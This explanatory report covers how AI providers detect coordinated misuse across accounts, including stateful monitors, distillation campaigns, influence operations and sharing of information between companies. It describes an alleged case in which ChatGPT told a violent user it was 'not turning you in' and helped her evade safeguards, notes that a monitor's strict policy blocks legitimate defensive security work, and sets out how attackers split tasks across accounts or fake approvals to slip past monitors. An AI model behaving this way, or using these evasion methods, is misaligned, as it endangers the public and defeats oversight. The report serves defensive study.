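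O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack to ChatGPT. Some of the work on the criteria had begun months before the letter. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

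The victims' families and survivors dispute OpenAI's account of the decision. Seven families sued in April 2026, and people who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints in September. The later complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the executive named in the complaints had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police.

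British Columbia filed its own lawsuit, arguing that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported in September that no court had tested the province's claims. Nobody knows what the police would have done with a report of violent messages, especially if the messages did not name the school.

The two sides also disagree about whether the first safeguard, the model's own refusals, worked. OpenAI tried to keep the conversations secret but lost, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. An amended complaint from December alleges that ChatGPT wrote stories with Van Rootselaar as the killer, according to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026). When she spoke of attacking a shopping mall,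 it allegedly told her it was "not turning you in". The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT helped her evade its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit details ChatGPT conversations before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI replied that the quotations were selective, that ChatGPT had refused to engage and had urged her to get help, and that none of her messages mentioned the school.

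### Where to set the threshold for telling the police

Many people write violent fiction, vent their anger or describe frightening thoughts to a chatbot without meaning to hurt anyone. This is a reason for a strict threshold for reporting users to the police, even though such a threshold looks like an obvious mistake after a shooting. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. If it had 500 million and wrongly reported one in 100,000, police would receive 5,000 reports about harmless people, some of whom might then stop asking for help.

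A lower threshold would also help less with recruits than with someone like Van Rootselaar. Her conversations alarmed the reviewers even though she named no target. A recruit who believes a cover story has no violent thoughts to discuss, and may not know the target or the date.

When a recruit reveals something alarming, a police report can do much more than a ban. A banned recruit knows they have been noticed and can warn the coordinator. Police can question the recruit and search their phone, which may contain the coordinator's messages, the payment details and the next task. The provider would have to act quickly, since some of the London arsonists did their job on the same day they heard about it.

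### Which recruits these safeguards would stop

| What the recruit does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Asks openly for help with something harmful | The model refuses, and the provider may ban the user or call the police |
| Asks for something harmful under a cover story | A good filter may catch it |
| Asks for many parts of one plan from the same account | A memory of the account may connect them, with many false alarms |
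| Asks for help with one task that is harmless in isolation | The model helps, and nobody reviews the account |
| Uses no AI, or runs an open-weight model privately | The provider sees nothing |

Per-user safeguards are most useful where a recruit needs a lot of specialized help. Someone trying to troubleshoot a dangerous experiment or break into a protected network will probably ask several questions that point to the purpose. Refusals and account reviews can then cut off the help the recruit needs, although the benchmark results show that a careful user can still get some of it.

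Safeguards that judge one user at a time are much less useful against the jobs that Russian and Iranian recruiters hand out. A recruit who photographs a railway, collects a parcel or keeps a laptop plugged in could describe the job truthfully to a chatbot and still get advice.

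## How monitoring across accounts works and what it has caught

A provider can compare conversations even when it finds nothing wrong in any single one. Accounts that serve one coordinator often share features that unrelated accounts do not.

Evidence that accounts are run together includes a shared network address, payment card, device or pattern of active hours. Their requests can also link them, by following the same template, covering the same subject or fitting together as parts of one plan. Any of these links can have an innocent explanation.

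| What the accounts share | Why it suggests a campaign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | One person may run them all | An office, a university or a popular VPN (a service that hides users' real addresses) |
| Payment card | One person pays for them all | A parent or an employer |
| Timing | Someone starts and stops them together | A school timetable or a deadline |
| Template | The users work from one script | Colleagues who pass on a useful prompt |
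| Parts of one plan | Someone divided up the work | A team with an ordinary project |

Suppose four new accounts ask a chatbot small questions about the same warehouse. One user asks when the last bus home leaves, another asks for a translation of the sign on the gate, a third asks for the opening hours of the café opposite, and the fourth asks how to send a long video of the building from an old phone. All four opened their accounts on the same afternoon, connected from the same network address and misspelled the street name in the same way.

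Suppose one in 100,000 groups of four new accounts serves a coordinator, and each of the four clues (the warehouse, the afternoon, the address and the misspelling) is 20 times as common in those groups as in others. One clue alone raises the chance that a group serves a coordinator to about 1 in 5,000, far too low to justify a ban. All four clues together multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000, raising the chance to about 62%.

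This multiplication is correct only if the clues are independent. If the four users are students at the college next door working on a class project from the same handout, that explains all four clues, and the true chance is close to zero.

### Earlier methods on social networks

Social networks had to solve this problem long before chatbot companies did. Researchers first looked for individual fake accounts. They began looking for coordination between accounts because sophisticated operations mixed automated accounts with human-run ones, according to *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on detecting influence operations on Telegram.

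One approach looks for synchronized actions. CopyCatch, a 2013 method, searched Facebook for groups of accounts that liked the same pages at around the same times (cited in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, 2026). One account's likes may look ordinary, but forty strangers seldom like the same ten obscure pages within an hour. SynchroTrap, a 2014 system, used the same idea on Facebook and Instagram and found more than two million malicious accounts in a month.

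Researchers also build similarity networks, in which each account is a point and a line joins two accounts that behave alike. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language accounts on X, explains that researchers compare what accounts share, such as links and hashtags, how they behave, and when they are active. If two accounts each posted 20 links and 15 of those are the same, they have 15 of 25 different links in common, a similarity of 60%. Two unrelated users might have one link in common or none. Analysts keep only the lines between the most similar accounts and examine the tight groups that remain.

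Language models have made matching wording weaker evidence of coordination. *TeleTwin* points out that every message in a campaign can now be a different paraphrase or translation, at no extra cost. Timing and shared links should remain useful for longer, because rewording a message doesn't change them.

A chatbot provider may still see all the paraphrases in one place. Anthropic describes an operator in Kenya who asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous public comment. The tweets would appear on X under many accounts and in many styles, but the requests for them came from one Claude account in a regular pattern.

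In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool it uses to group its users' conversations. A model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model names each group, so staff can see patterns without reading individual chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such summaries, reproduces a prompt for the naming step. It contains instructions to write a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, with "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as a good example. Anthropic said Clio had helped it find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke its rules.

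Clio analyzes past conversations in batches, so it can find a spam network that has been running for weeks but is too slow to stop an attack as it happens.

### A monitor that remembers other users

The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 tries to do this in real time. They call it "stateful" because it keeps a memory of earlier requests from all users. Each new request goes through five steps:

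1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor, which is a small language model, rates how suspicious the conversation looks on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Assign.** The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters of requests and puts the request in the closest one.
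4. **Accumulate.** The cluster stores the request and its score, drops duplicates and adds up its highest scores.
5. **Escalate.** If that total is high enough, or the new request is fairly suspicious on its own, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster. It then allows or refuses the request.

The rule for assigning a request with embedding e to one of M clusters, whose centres are c₁ to c_M, is

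j* = arg max ⟨e, c_j⟩, for j from 1 to M.

Here ⟨e, c_j⟩ is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A higher value means a closer match, and j* is the cluster with the highest value. If that value is below a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins cluster j*, and the cluster's centre shifts slightly toward the request. For example, if a toy embedding has two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and two clusters are centred on (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dot products are 0.6 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the request joins the cluster centred on (0, 1).

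Comparing a request with the cluster centres takes little compute because there are far fewer centres than requests. With a million stored requests in 5,000 clusters, the system makes 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Rebuilding all the clusters from scratch would require comparing about 500 billion pairs. The step that takes the most compute, in which a model reads several conversations, happens so rarely that about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than they would with an ordinary monitor.

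Suppose the system adds up the three highest scores in a cluster and escalates the cluster if the total reaches 1.2. Four accounts send requests that score 0.3, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5. An ordinary monitor that flags anything above 0.7 would pass them all, but the top three add up to 1.35, so this system would escalate the cluster. Adding up every score would not work, because thousands of harmless requests about any popular subject would eventually reach the limit. The system also requires several earlier requests to exceed a minimum score, so one alarming conversation cannot bring its whole cluster under suspicion.

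The model that reads across accounts has instructions to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than evidence repeated within one session, and not to refuse a request just because someone mentions a software vulnerability.

This design suits a campaign whose parts resemble each other. It might miss the four users in the warehouse example, because it could group the question about the bus with other questions about buses, and the translation request with other translation requests.

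### How much the memory helped

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on hacking exercises that AI agents carried out with each task split across accounts. In a preliminary test, an ordinary monitor caught almost every attack that stayed within one conversation but only about 20% of those spread across accounts. On average, it caught an attack within one conversation while the attacker was still gaining access, whereas a spread-out attack could be nearly complete by the time it was caught.

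For the main test, the researchers simulated traffic by hiding 50 spread-out attacks among recorded sessions of AI agents doing harmless programming and web tasks. They repeated this five times with new harmless sessions. Both monitors used the same small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, so the difference between them came from the memory.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
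|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The ordinary monitor's 55% here is not comparable with its 20% in the preliminary test, because the two tests used different tasks and settings. At the same false-positive rate, the stateful monitor's memory raised recall by about 11 percentage points, but a third of the campaigns still got through. The benefit looks larger for a provider that insists on catching 85% of campaigns. The stateful monitor would then wrongly refuse about 1,170 of 27,200 harmless conversations, compared with about 2,450 for the ordinary one.

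The stateful monitor also flagged attacks sooner. In the slowest cases, attackers took 25.4 harmful steps before it flagged them, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor, or about 30% fewer. Part of this difference comes from catching more campaigns rather than catching the same ones earlier. In this comparison, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and the ordinary one caught 68.3%, and when a monitor missed a campaign, the researchers counted the harmful steps up to the end of the attack.

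The simulated traffic probably makes the task look easier than it would be for a real provider. Hacking is easier to distinguish from ordinary programming than from professional security testing by customers, and the researchers' rules treated all such testing as forbidden. According to the monitor's instructions, this policy can block legitimate defensive work. Harmful use is also much rarer in real traffic than one conversation in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as the amount of harmless traffic grows very large.

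### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor and made more than 100,000 attempts. Unlike a real attacker, they could see each request's suspicion score and cluster and could erase the monitor's memory.

The monitor had two weaknesses. Differences in wording could scatter one campaign over several neighbouring clusters, and ambiguous requests could stay in memory too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by checking each request against a group of related clusters and by ranking the stored evidence so that only the most suspicious items reach the final model. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which attackers tried to deceive that model with fake approvals and similar tricks. It also caught all 29 sessions in which attackers split a task within one conversation.

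The attackers reused tricks across accounts, and to the researchers' surprise, this also helped the monitor catch ordinary jailbreaks. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but within a single conversation the rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens.

### Linking accounts by their questions alone

A careful operator can hide network addresses and payments. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested what a provider could still learn from the requests themselves. Khilar used about a million real messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and treated each internet address as an account. Khilar then added 50 accounts under one attacker's control, none busier than a typical user. Together they sent about 1,640 requests a week to copy the model's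 abilities.

Khilar's monitor looks for a group of accounts whose subjects differ from normal traffic in the same direction. Each week, it compares the most closely matched group with the groups it found in earlier weeks. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately had caught essentially none. Campaigns that looked more like ordinary use were harder to find.

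The main obstacle is that innocent people also act together. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company may send the same template from several accounts. Khilar calls this the "benign-coordination barrier". A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive innocent group that week. In one test, a few accounts worked through a public set of mathematics questions, as a customer comparing models might. The monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for the attacker. The monitor can therefore detect coordination, but a person or another model has to determine whether it is harmful.

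Patience can make up for weak evidence. By a standard result in statistics, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D weeks

to detect a campaign that continues at the same level, where α is the false-alarm rate the provider accepts and D measures how much a week with the campaign differs from a week without it. If α is 1% and D is 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks. That could be fast enough for a company copying a model over several months. It would be useless against recruits who hear about a job in the morning and do it that night.

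Content may be more useful for finding the rest of a campaign than for discovering it. When an early version of the monitor raised a correct alarm, nearly all the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31% of the campaign's 50 accounts. When Khilar started from 30% of the campaign's accounts, the method found 96 to 100% of them. That result used idealized settings and assumed the provider knew the campaign's size. But if it holds up in practice, one confession or seized phone could lead a provider to many other accounts.

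The campaign's accounts also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each main test. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably with few false alarms.

### Companies that copied Claude

The largest groups of linked accounts that AI companies have reported belonged to rival AI developers, who used them for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies often do this with their own models, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of secretly doing it to Claude, through more than 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses the model heavily might reach.

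| Company | Exchanges | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods, plus technical data attached to requests that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Technical data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Technical data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

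The content of the prompts was also evidence. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. This would seem harmless if a customer sent it once, but variations arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Moonshot used several kinds of account, which made its campaign harder to recognize as a single operation. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

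Bans did not stop the campaigns for long. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fake accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, the service replaced it with another. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made the pattern harder to see.

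By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, over nine times the total it had reported in February. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second.

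Some of Alibaba's accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and another company, Xiaomi. Shared infrastructure can therefore show that two customers use the same reseller without showing that they work together. Anthropic found the same problem when it investigated an account used to draft a grant application for research on pox viruses. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A provider that treated everyone behind such a relay as part of one campaign would wrongly link them.

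Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to the organization behind them and act against the whole operation, instead of banning accounts one at a time. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity. Outsiders cannot check its attributions, which depend on its own logs and concern its competitors. But Anthropic says other companies in the industry sometimes saw the same operators. In October 2026, The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* reported that OpenAI had linked more than 15,000 accounts to an attempt to distill its model.

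Copying a model is unusually easy to detect in one respect, because it takes an enormous number of similar requests. If a sabotage coordinator's 50 recruits each asked a chatbot three questions, the provider would have only 150 requests to examine.

### Propaganda and fraud networks

Propaganda and fraud networks are usually much smaller than the distillation campaigns, and investigators often need evidence from outside the chatbot to connect the networks' accounts. The simplest link may be a reused email address. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords.

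OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company banned. Users in one group wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and asked for comments written as if by ordinary Americans worried about electricity prices. The other group produced posts against American tariffs.

OpenAI then followed the tariff posts to X, where it found accounts falsely claiming that ChatGPT had exposed their data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so ChatGPT's logs alone would not have revealed them. But one had reposted the tariff group's work, and accounts from both sets had quoted the same post by a stranger within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI concluded that they probably belonged to one operation.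 It also found images that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but did not consider this enough to prove a connection.

Anthropic found a one-person network in Bangladesh. The operator rotated among 29 Claude accounts and used a program that requested fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. Switching accounts did not hide this format. Anthropic expected the operator to return and built a detector for the pattern.

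Some bans cover a wider operation. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts connected with scams in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel. The users wrote in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any sign of the language from their posts. OpenAI examined those posts and then the institute's website, where 34 of the 36 articles it checked were copies of other people's work.

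Sometimes a single account reveals a large organization. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on secret campaigns against critics of the government. The reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, much of it using other AI models. OpenAI learned about these people from the requests of someone who managed the work, without comparing accounts.

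### Mostly one operator, seldom a crowd

Nearly all these successes concern Sybil accounts, in which one operator's habits, tools or payments recur.

A few cases came closer to a group of real people. Anthropic linked at least four people to an Iranian opposition group, although they shared no account infrastructure and showed no signs of working together. They used the same AI agent platform, followed the same rules in every workspace and kept referring to "our contract". But the four worked for the group's official media outlets, so they had an employer and common documents. Anthropic could not establish how far the group's leaders controlled their work.

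OpenAI found a Cambodian romance scam with separate teams for finding victims, receiving them and supervising staff. Workers used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking colleagues, and to write reports that listed each victim and the staff assigned to them. Some gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. Most recruits would probably be more discreet, and people with one small task wouldn't write staff reports.

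In the case most like the use of unwitting recruits, Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local employees did not know they worked for a Russian group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators exposed the scheme because they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. If they had written those reports without it, OpenAI would have had to recognize the scheme from the requests of employees who believed they had ordinary jobs.

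## What monitoring across accounts cannot catch, and what sharing between companies adds

How much a provider can learn about a campaign depends on who in it uses AI and whose computers run the model. If the Latin American staff of the Russian front organization had been the only ones using a chatbot, their requests would probably have looked like those of any small research institute.

| Case | Evidence a provider may have | Evidence that is missing |
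|---|---|---|
| Sybil accounts | Shared network addresses, payments, devices, hours or templates, and often every part of the plan | The operator's identity, if the accounts come from a reseller |
| Genuine crowd using AI | A common subject or date, and sometimes wording copied from the coordinator | A shared device, payment or address, and often any sign of the purpose |
| Crowd whose coordinator alone uses AI | The plan, recruitment messages or progress reports, in one or a few accounts | Any conversation with a recruit, and usually the recruits' names |
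| Crowd running open-weight models privately | None | Everything, including how many people are involved |

The four users in the warehouse example stood out because they asked about the same building on the same afternoon and shared an address and a misspelling. Suppose instead that a hundred recruits in a hundred towns each ask about a local night bus, in their own words and on their own phones. If recruits ask such questions no more often than other people do, even all hundred questions together leave the odds of a campaign unchanged. A better classifier would not help, because the evidence that connects these recruits is in the coordinator's messages to them, which are on another service.

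Recruits who ask about parts of a technical plan leave more evidence, but perhaps not much more. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues mapped how a small language model represents different requests internally. When an attacker split a dangerous question into parts, most of the parts lay close to harmless questions, whereas jailbreak attempts lay close to the dangerous questions that models refuse. The more parts the attacker made, the more harmless they looked. A monitor that groups requests by meaning might therefore group a recruit's question with biology students' questions instead of the other recruits' questions.

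When only the coordinator uses AI, one account can contain the whole plan, which is better evidence than a provider would get from any number of recruits. But closing that account doesn't stop recruits who already have their instructions. The provider can't ban them because they were never its customers, so it can only alert someone who can find them.

### Ten campaigns in ten million conversations

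Even where linking evidence exists, a provider has to find it among a very large number of innocent conversations. In the harder of its two main tests, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. Suppose a provider has ten campaigns hidden among ten million harmless conversations. At those rates, the monitor would catch six or seven campaigns and wrongly refuse 147,000 conversations, about 22,000 for each campaign caught.

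Brown and colleagues tested traffic with at most 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If each of the ten campaigns consisted of 50 conversations, the ratio in this calculation would be 20,000 to one. The monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, so it would probably catch fewer than six campaigns. But the false-positive rate might be lower in practice. Reflection's probe for its Beam model raised about a tenth as many false alarms on ordinary coding sessions as on deliberately difficult ones. If the stateful monitor improved by the same factor, it would still wrongly flag 14,700 conversations, or about 2,200 per campaign caught.

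Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. In the experiment, the model only refused the flagged request. Many companies could accept 147,000 customers having to rephrase an innocent question, but not 147,000 wrongful bans or police reports. Spending five minutes checking each flagged conversation would take 12,250 hours, or roughly seven years for one full-time employee. A large provider may handle ten million conversations in less than a day.

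Reviewing clusters instead of single conversations reduces the work. If the 147,000 false flags fell into clusters of 50, reviewers would have 2,940 clusters to check, or about 450 for each campaign caught. At half an hour per cluster, checking all 2,940 would take 1,470 hours. Reviewers would also see when conversations share a date or wording, which they couldn't see from a single conversation. However, a wrong decision about a cluster affects 50 people at once, and the method only works if the campaign's conversations end up in the same cluster.

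Financial investigators already work with groups of reports. In 2023 the Dutch financial intelligence unit received 2,334,167 reports of unusual transactions and produced 17,848 case files on suspicious ones (FIU-the Netherlands, 2024), or about one file for every 131 reports.

### Classes, companies and protest movements

Suppose one in 1,000 groups that coordinate their use of a chatbot intends harm. A provider that treated every coordinated group as a misuse campaign would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

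Some innocent groups, such as a class with a deadline or colleagues who share a template, are easy to recognize. A protest movement is much harder to tell from a sabotage campaign, because it too has organizers, a date, a target and many volunteers with small jobs. The volunteers may ask about police powers, road closures and how to keep their messages private, and may have good reasons not to tell a chatbot why.

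The civil-liberties objection is that a provider looking for hidden groups will end up with lists of their apparent members, and that a government could demand those lists. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force a civil rights organization to hand over its membership list, because exposure would deter people from joining. The ruling restricts governments but does not stop companies from compiling such lists for their own purposes. Using scattered data to infer who belongs to a group is much the same task whether the members are saboteurs or dissidents, and the abuses of Claude that Anthropic reported in September 2026 included surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents.

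Monitoring across accounts also raises a question of fairness. Unlike with a safeguard that checks each user separately, a customer may be refused partly because of what strangers asked the week before. The customer has no way to know this or to explain the coincidence.

Providers can reply that most of this analysis involves no human reader. Anthropic's staff see Clio's summaries instead of the conversations, though the summaries can leak private details. The stateful monitor rarely has a model read several users' requests together. These measures protect the great majority of users, but they offer less protection to a group the monitor flags, because someone then has to open the conversations and find out who wrote them. If the group turns out to be a protest movement, the provider has already collected the information the protesters wanted to keep private.

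### When a campaign uses several companies

In the warehouse example, a provider that could see all four accounts would put the chance of a campaign at about 62%. Suppose instead that two of the users have accounts with one company and two with another. A coincidence between two people is less surprising than one among four, so let each of the four clues multiply the odds by 5 instead of 20. The four clues then multiply the odds by 625, and each company would put the chance of a campaign at only about 0.6%. Neither company would act, although together they have all the evidence.

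Companies can exchange indicators, which are technical details such as network addresses, email addresses or payment wallets that others can look up in their own records. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic said it was sharing indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

Indicators work well against Sybil accounts because an operator tends to reuse them. When the accounts belong to different people, an indicator from one recruit's account would usually lead only to the same recruit's account at another company. The exceptions are things the coordinator gives to every recruit, such as written instructions or a contact's name, but a recruit with a simple job may never show either to a chatbot.

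The main formal arrangement belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share certain information about risks from the most capable models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the companies taking part are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and what they share must fall into one of three categories:

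- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or to manipulate them
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or hacking

This list clearly covers a jailbreak that a coordinator hands out to recruits. It does not seem to cover a group of accounts asking innocent questions about railway lines, because the users have not attacked a model, found a flaw in one or revealed a dangerous capability. The agreement allows members to use what they receive to build profiles of threat actors, which might help once a company has identified a coordinator who also attacks models. But it does not seem designed to identify the coordinator of an arson campaign in the first place.

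The Forum says it deliberately kept the scope narrow because vague mandates give people too much information they cannot use. The base-rate example supports this. If each of the six member companies had 147,000 false flags and shared them all, each would receive 735,000 from the others.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that its information-sharing arrangement has led to concrete security improvements. Another Forum document, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and describes plans for a trial with other AI companies. Neither document says whether members have found any campaigns by sharing information, or how many.

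Competitors cooperate most readily when they are the victims. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet (Google's parent company) announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Each company loses money if a rival copies its model. It gains much less by helping another company notice that one of that company's customers may be photographing a power station for a stranger.

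### What the law protects and requires

The Forum lists legal liability, regulatory penalties and loss of competitive advantage among the fears that stop companies from sharing. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these fears for information about hacking. It protects companies from liability when they voluntarily share cyber threat intelligence with government agencies (Defense One, 2026) and includes an exemption from antitrust law (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026).

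The law first expired in September 2025. Congress renewed it retroactively in February 2026, but only until the end of September, and a stopgap keeps its protections in place until December 11, 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. Even a permanent law of this kind would do little in the cases where recruits matter most, because those involve plans such as burning down a warehouse, which are not cyber threats.

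Compulsory reporting starts too late to help much. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law require developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these duties, which begin when a specific event meets a legal definition, from the voluntary exchange of early warnings. Four odd questions about a warehouse are at most an early warning. The Forum also cautions that companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report.

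Several proposals would create a central place for such information. The White House ordered an information-sharing centre for AI security in 2025, but in February 2026 a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency did not know when it would be ready, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July 2026, Hersman (2026) argued for an "AI threat fusion center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. In August, an industry group announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Muncaster (2026) in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

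### Models on a private computer

Providers cannot share conversations that none of them has, such as those with a model running on a user's own computer. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a RAND paper, estimated how much a malicious user could do with models small enough to run at home.

Puri collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% across six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then took historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, divided each into tasks such as writing a post or producing an image, and measured the computing power needed to do those tasks with AI. Consumer hardware could handle nearly all the campaigns. Ten older graphics processors, costing a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would have been enough for even the highest estimates.

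The study examined computing power, not whether the work would succeed. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) were good enough for the work, and acknowledged that nobody had fully proved this. Developers may also have tuned some models to do well on the tests.

The campaigns Puri studied consist mostly of messages, images and voices, which a recruiter also needs. Puri cites research in which open models with only seven billion parameters were more persuasive on political questions than a human comparison group. Small models are weaker as technical experts. In the experiments on split biology questions, the seven-billion-parameter model that played the attacker did little better than guessing when it worked alone. For now, providers are most likely to miss the planning, translation and recruitment behind simple jobs, and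 least likely to miss a recruit who needs expert help. Recruits who need expert help may also become easier to miss if models keep shrinking at this rate.

Governments could not easily close this gap by restricting computer chips. Puri found that ordinary business and research uses, such as transcribing calls or predicting protein structures, needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop these legitimate uses.

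### What banks gained by pooling data

Banks have faced a similar problem for much longer. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals divide larger sums into smaller deposits. They also use money mules, people who let others pass money through their accounts, sometimes without knowing where it came from. If ten mules each deposit $9,000 at a different bank, each bank sees one real person with an ordinary history depositing what could be savings.

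Two experiments by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, measured how much a wider view of payments adds to detection. *Project Hertha*, run by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, simulated a year of payments in one country, with 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. In one type of scheme, called fan-out, a single account sends money to many others, as a coordinator who pays recruits might. Illicit accounts made up 1% of the total, and each detection system could flag 1% of accounts.

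Banks working separately found 44% of the illicit accounts. The operator of the payment system, which could see transfers between all the banks but knew less about each customer, found 39%. When the banks also used the operator's findings, they caught 12% more, which would bring them to about 49%. The gain was 26% for types of scheme the system had not been trained on, and the view across banks doubled detection accuracy for some complex schemes involving many accounts at different banks.

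An earlier simulation produced a much larger improvement. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* reports that joint analysis detected up to three times as much laundering in complex schemes and reduced false positives by up to 80%. The simulation covered 29 financial institutions in six countries and more than 155,000 accounts, according to the Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Aurora's figures are maximums. It compared joint analysis using machine learning with the rules banks apply separately today, so some of the improvement may come from better methods rather than pooling. Hertha shared less information and stayed within one country. Both used artificial data, and in Hertha experts designed the criminals' behaviour. Real launderers may behave differently, especially once they know about the system.

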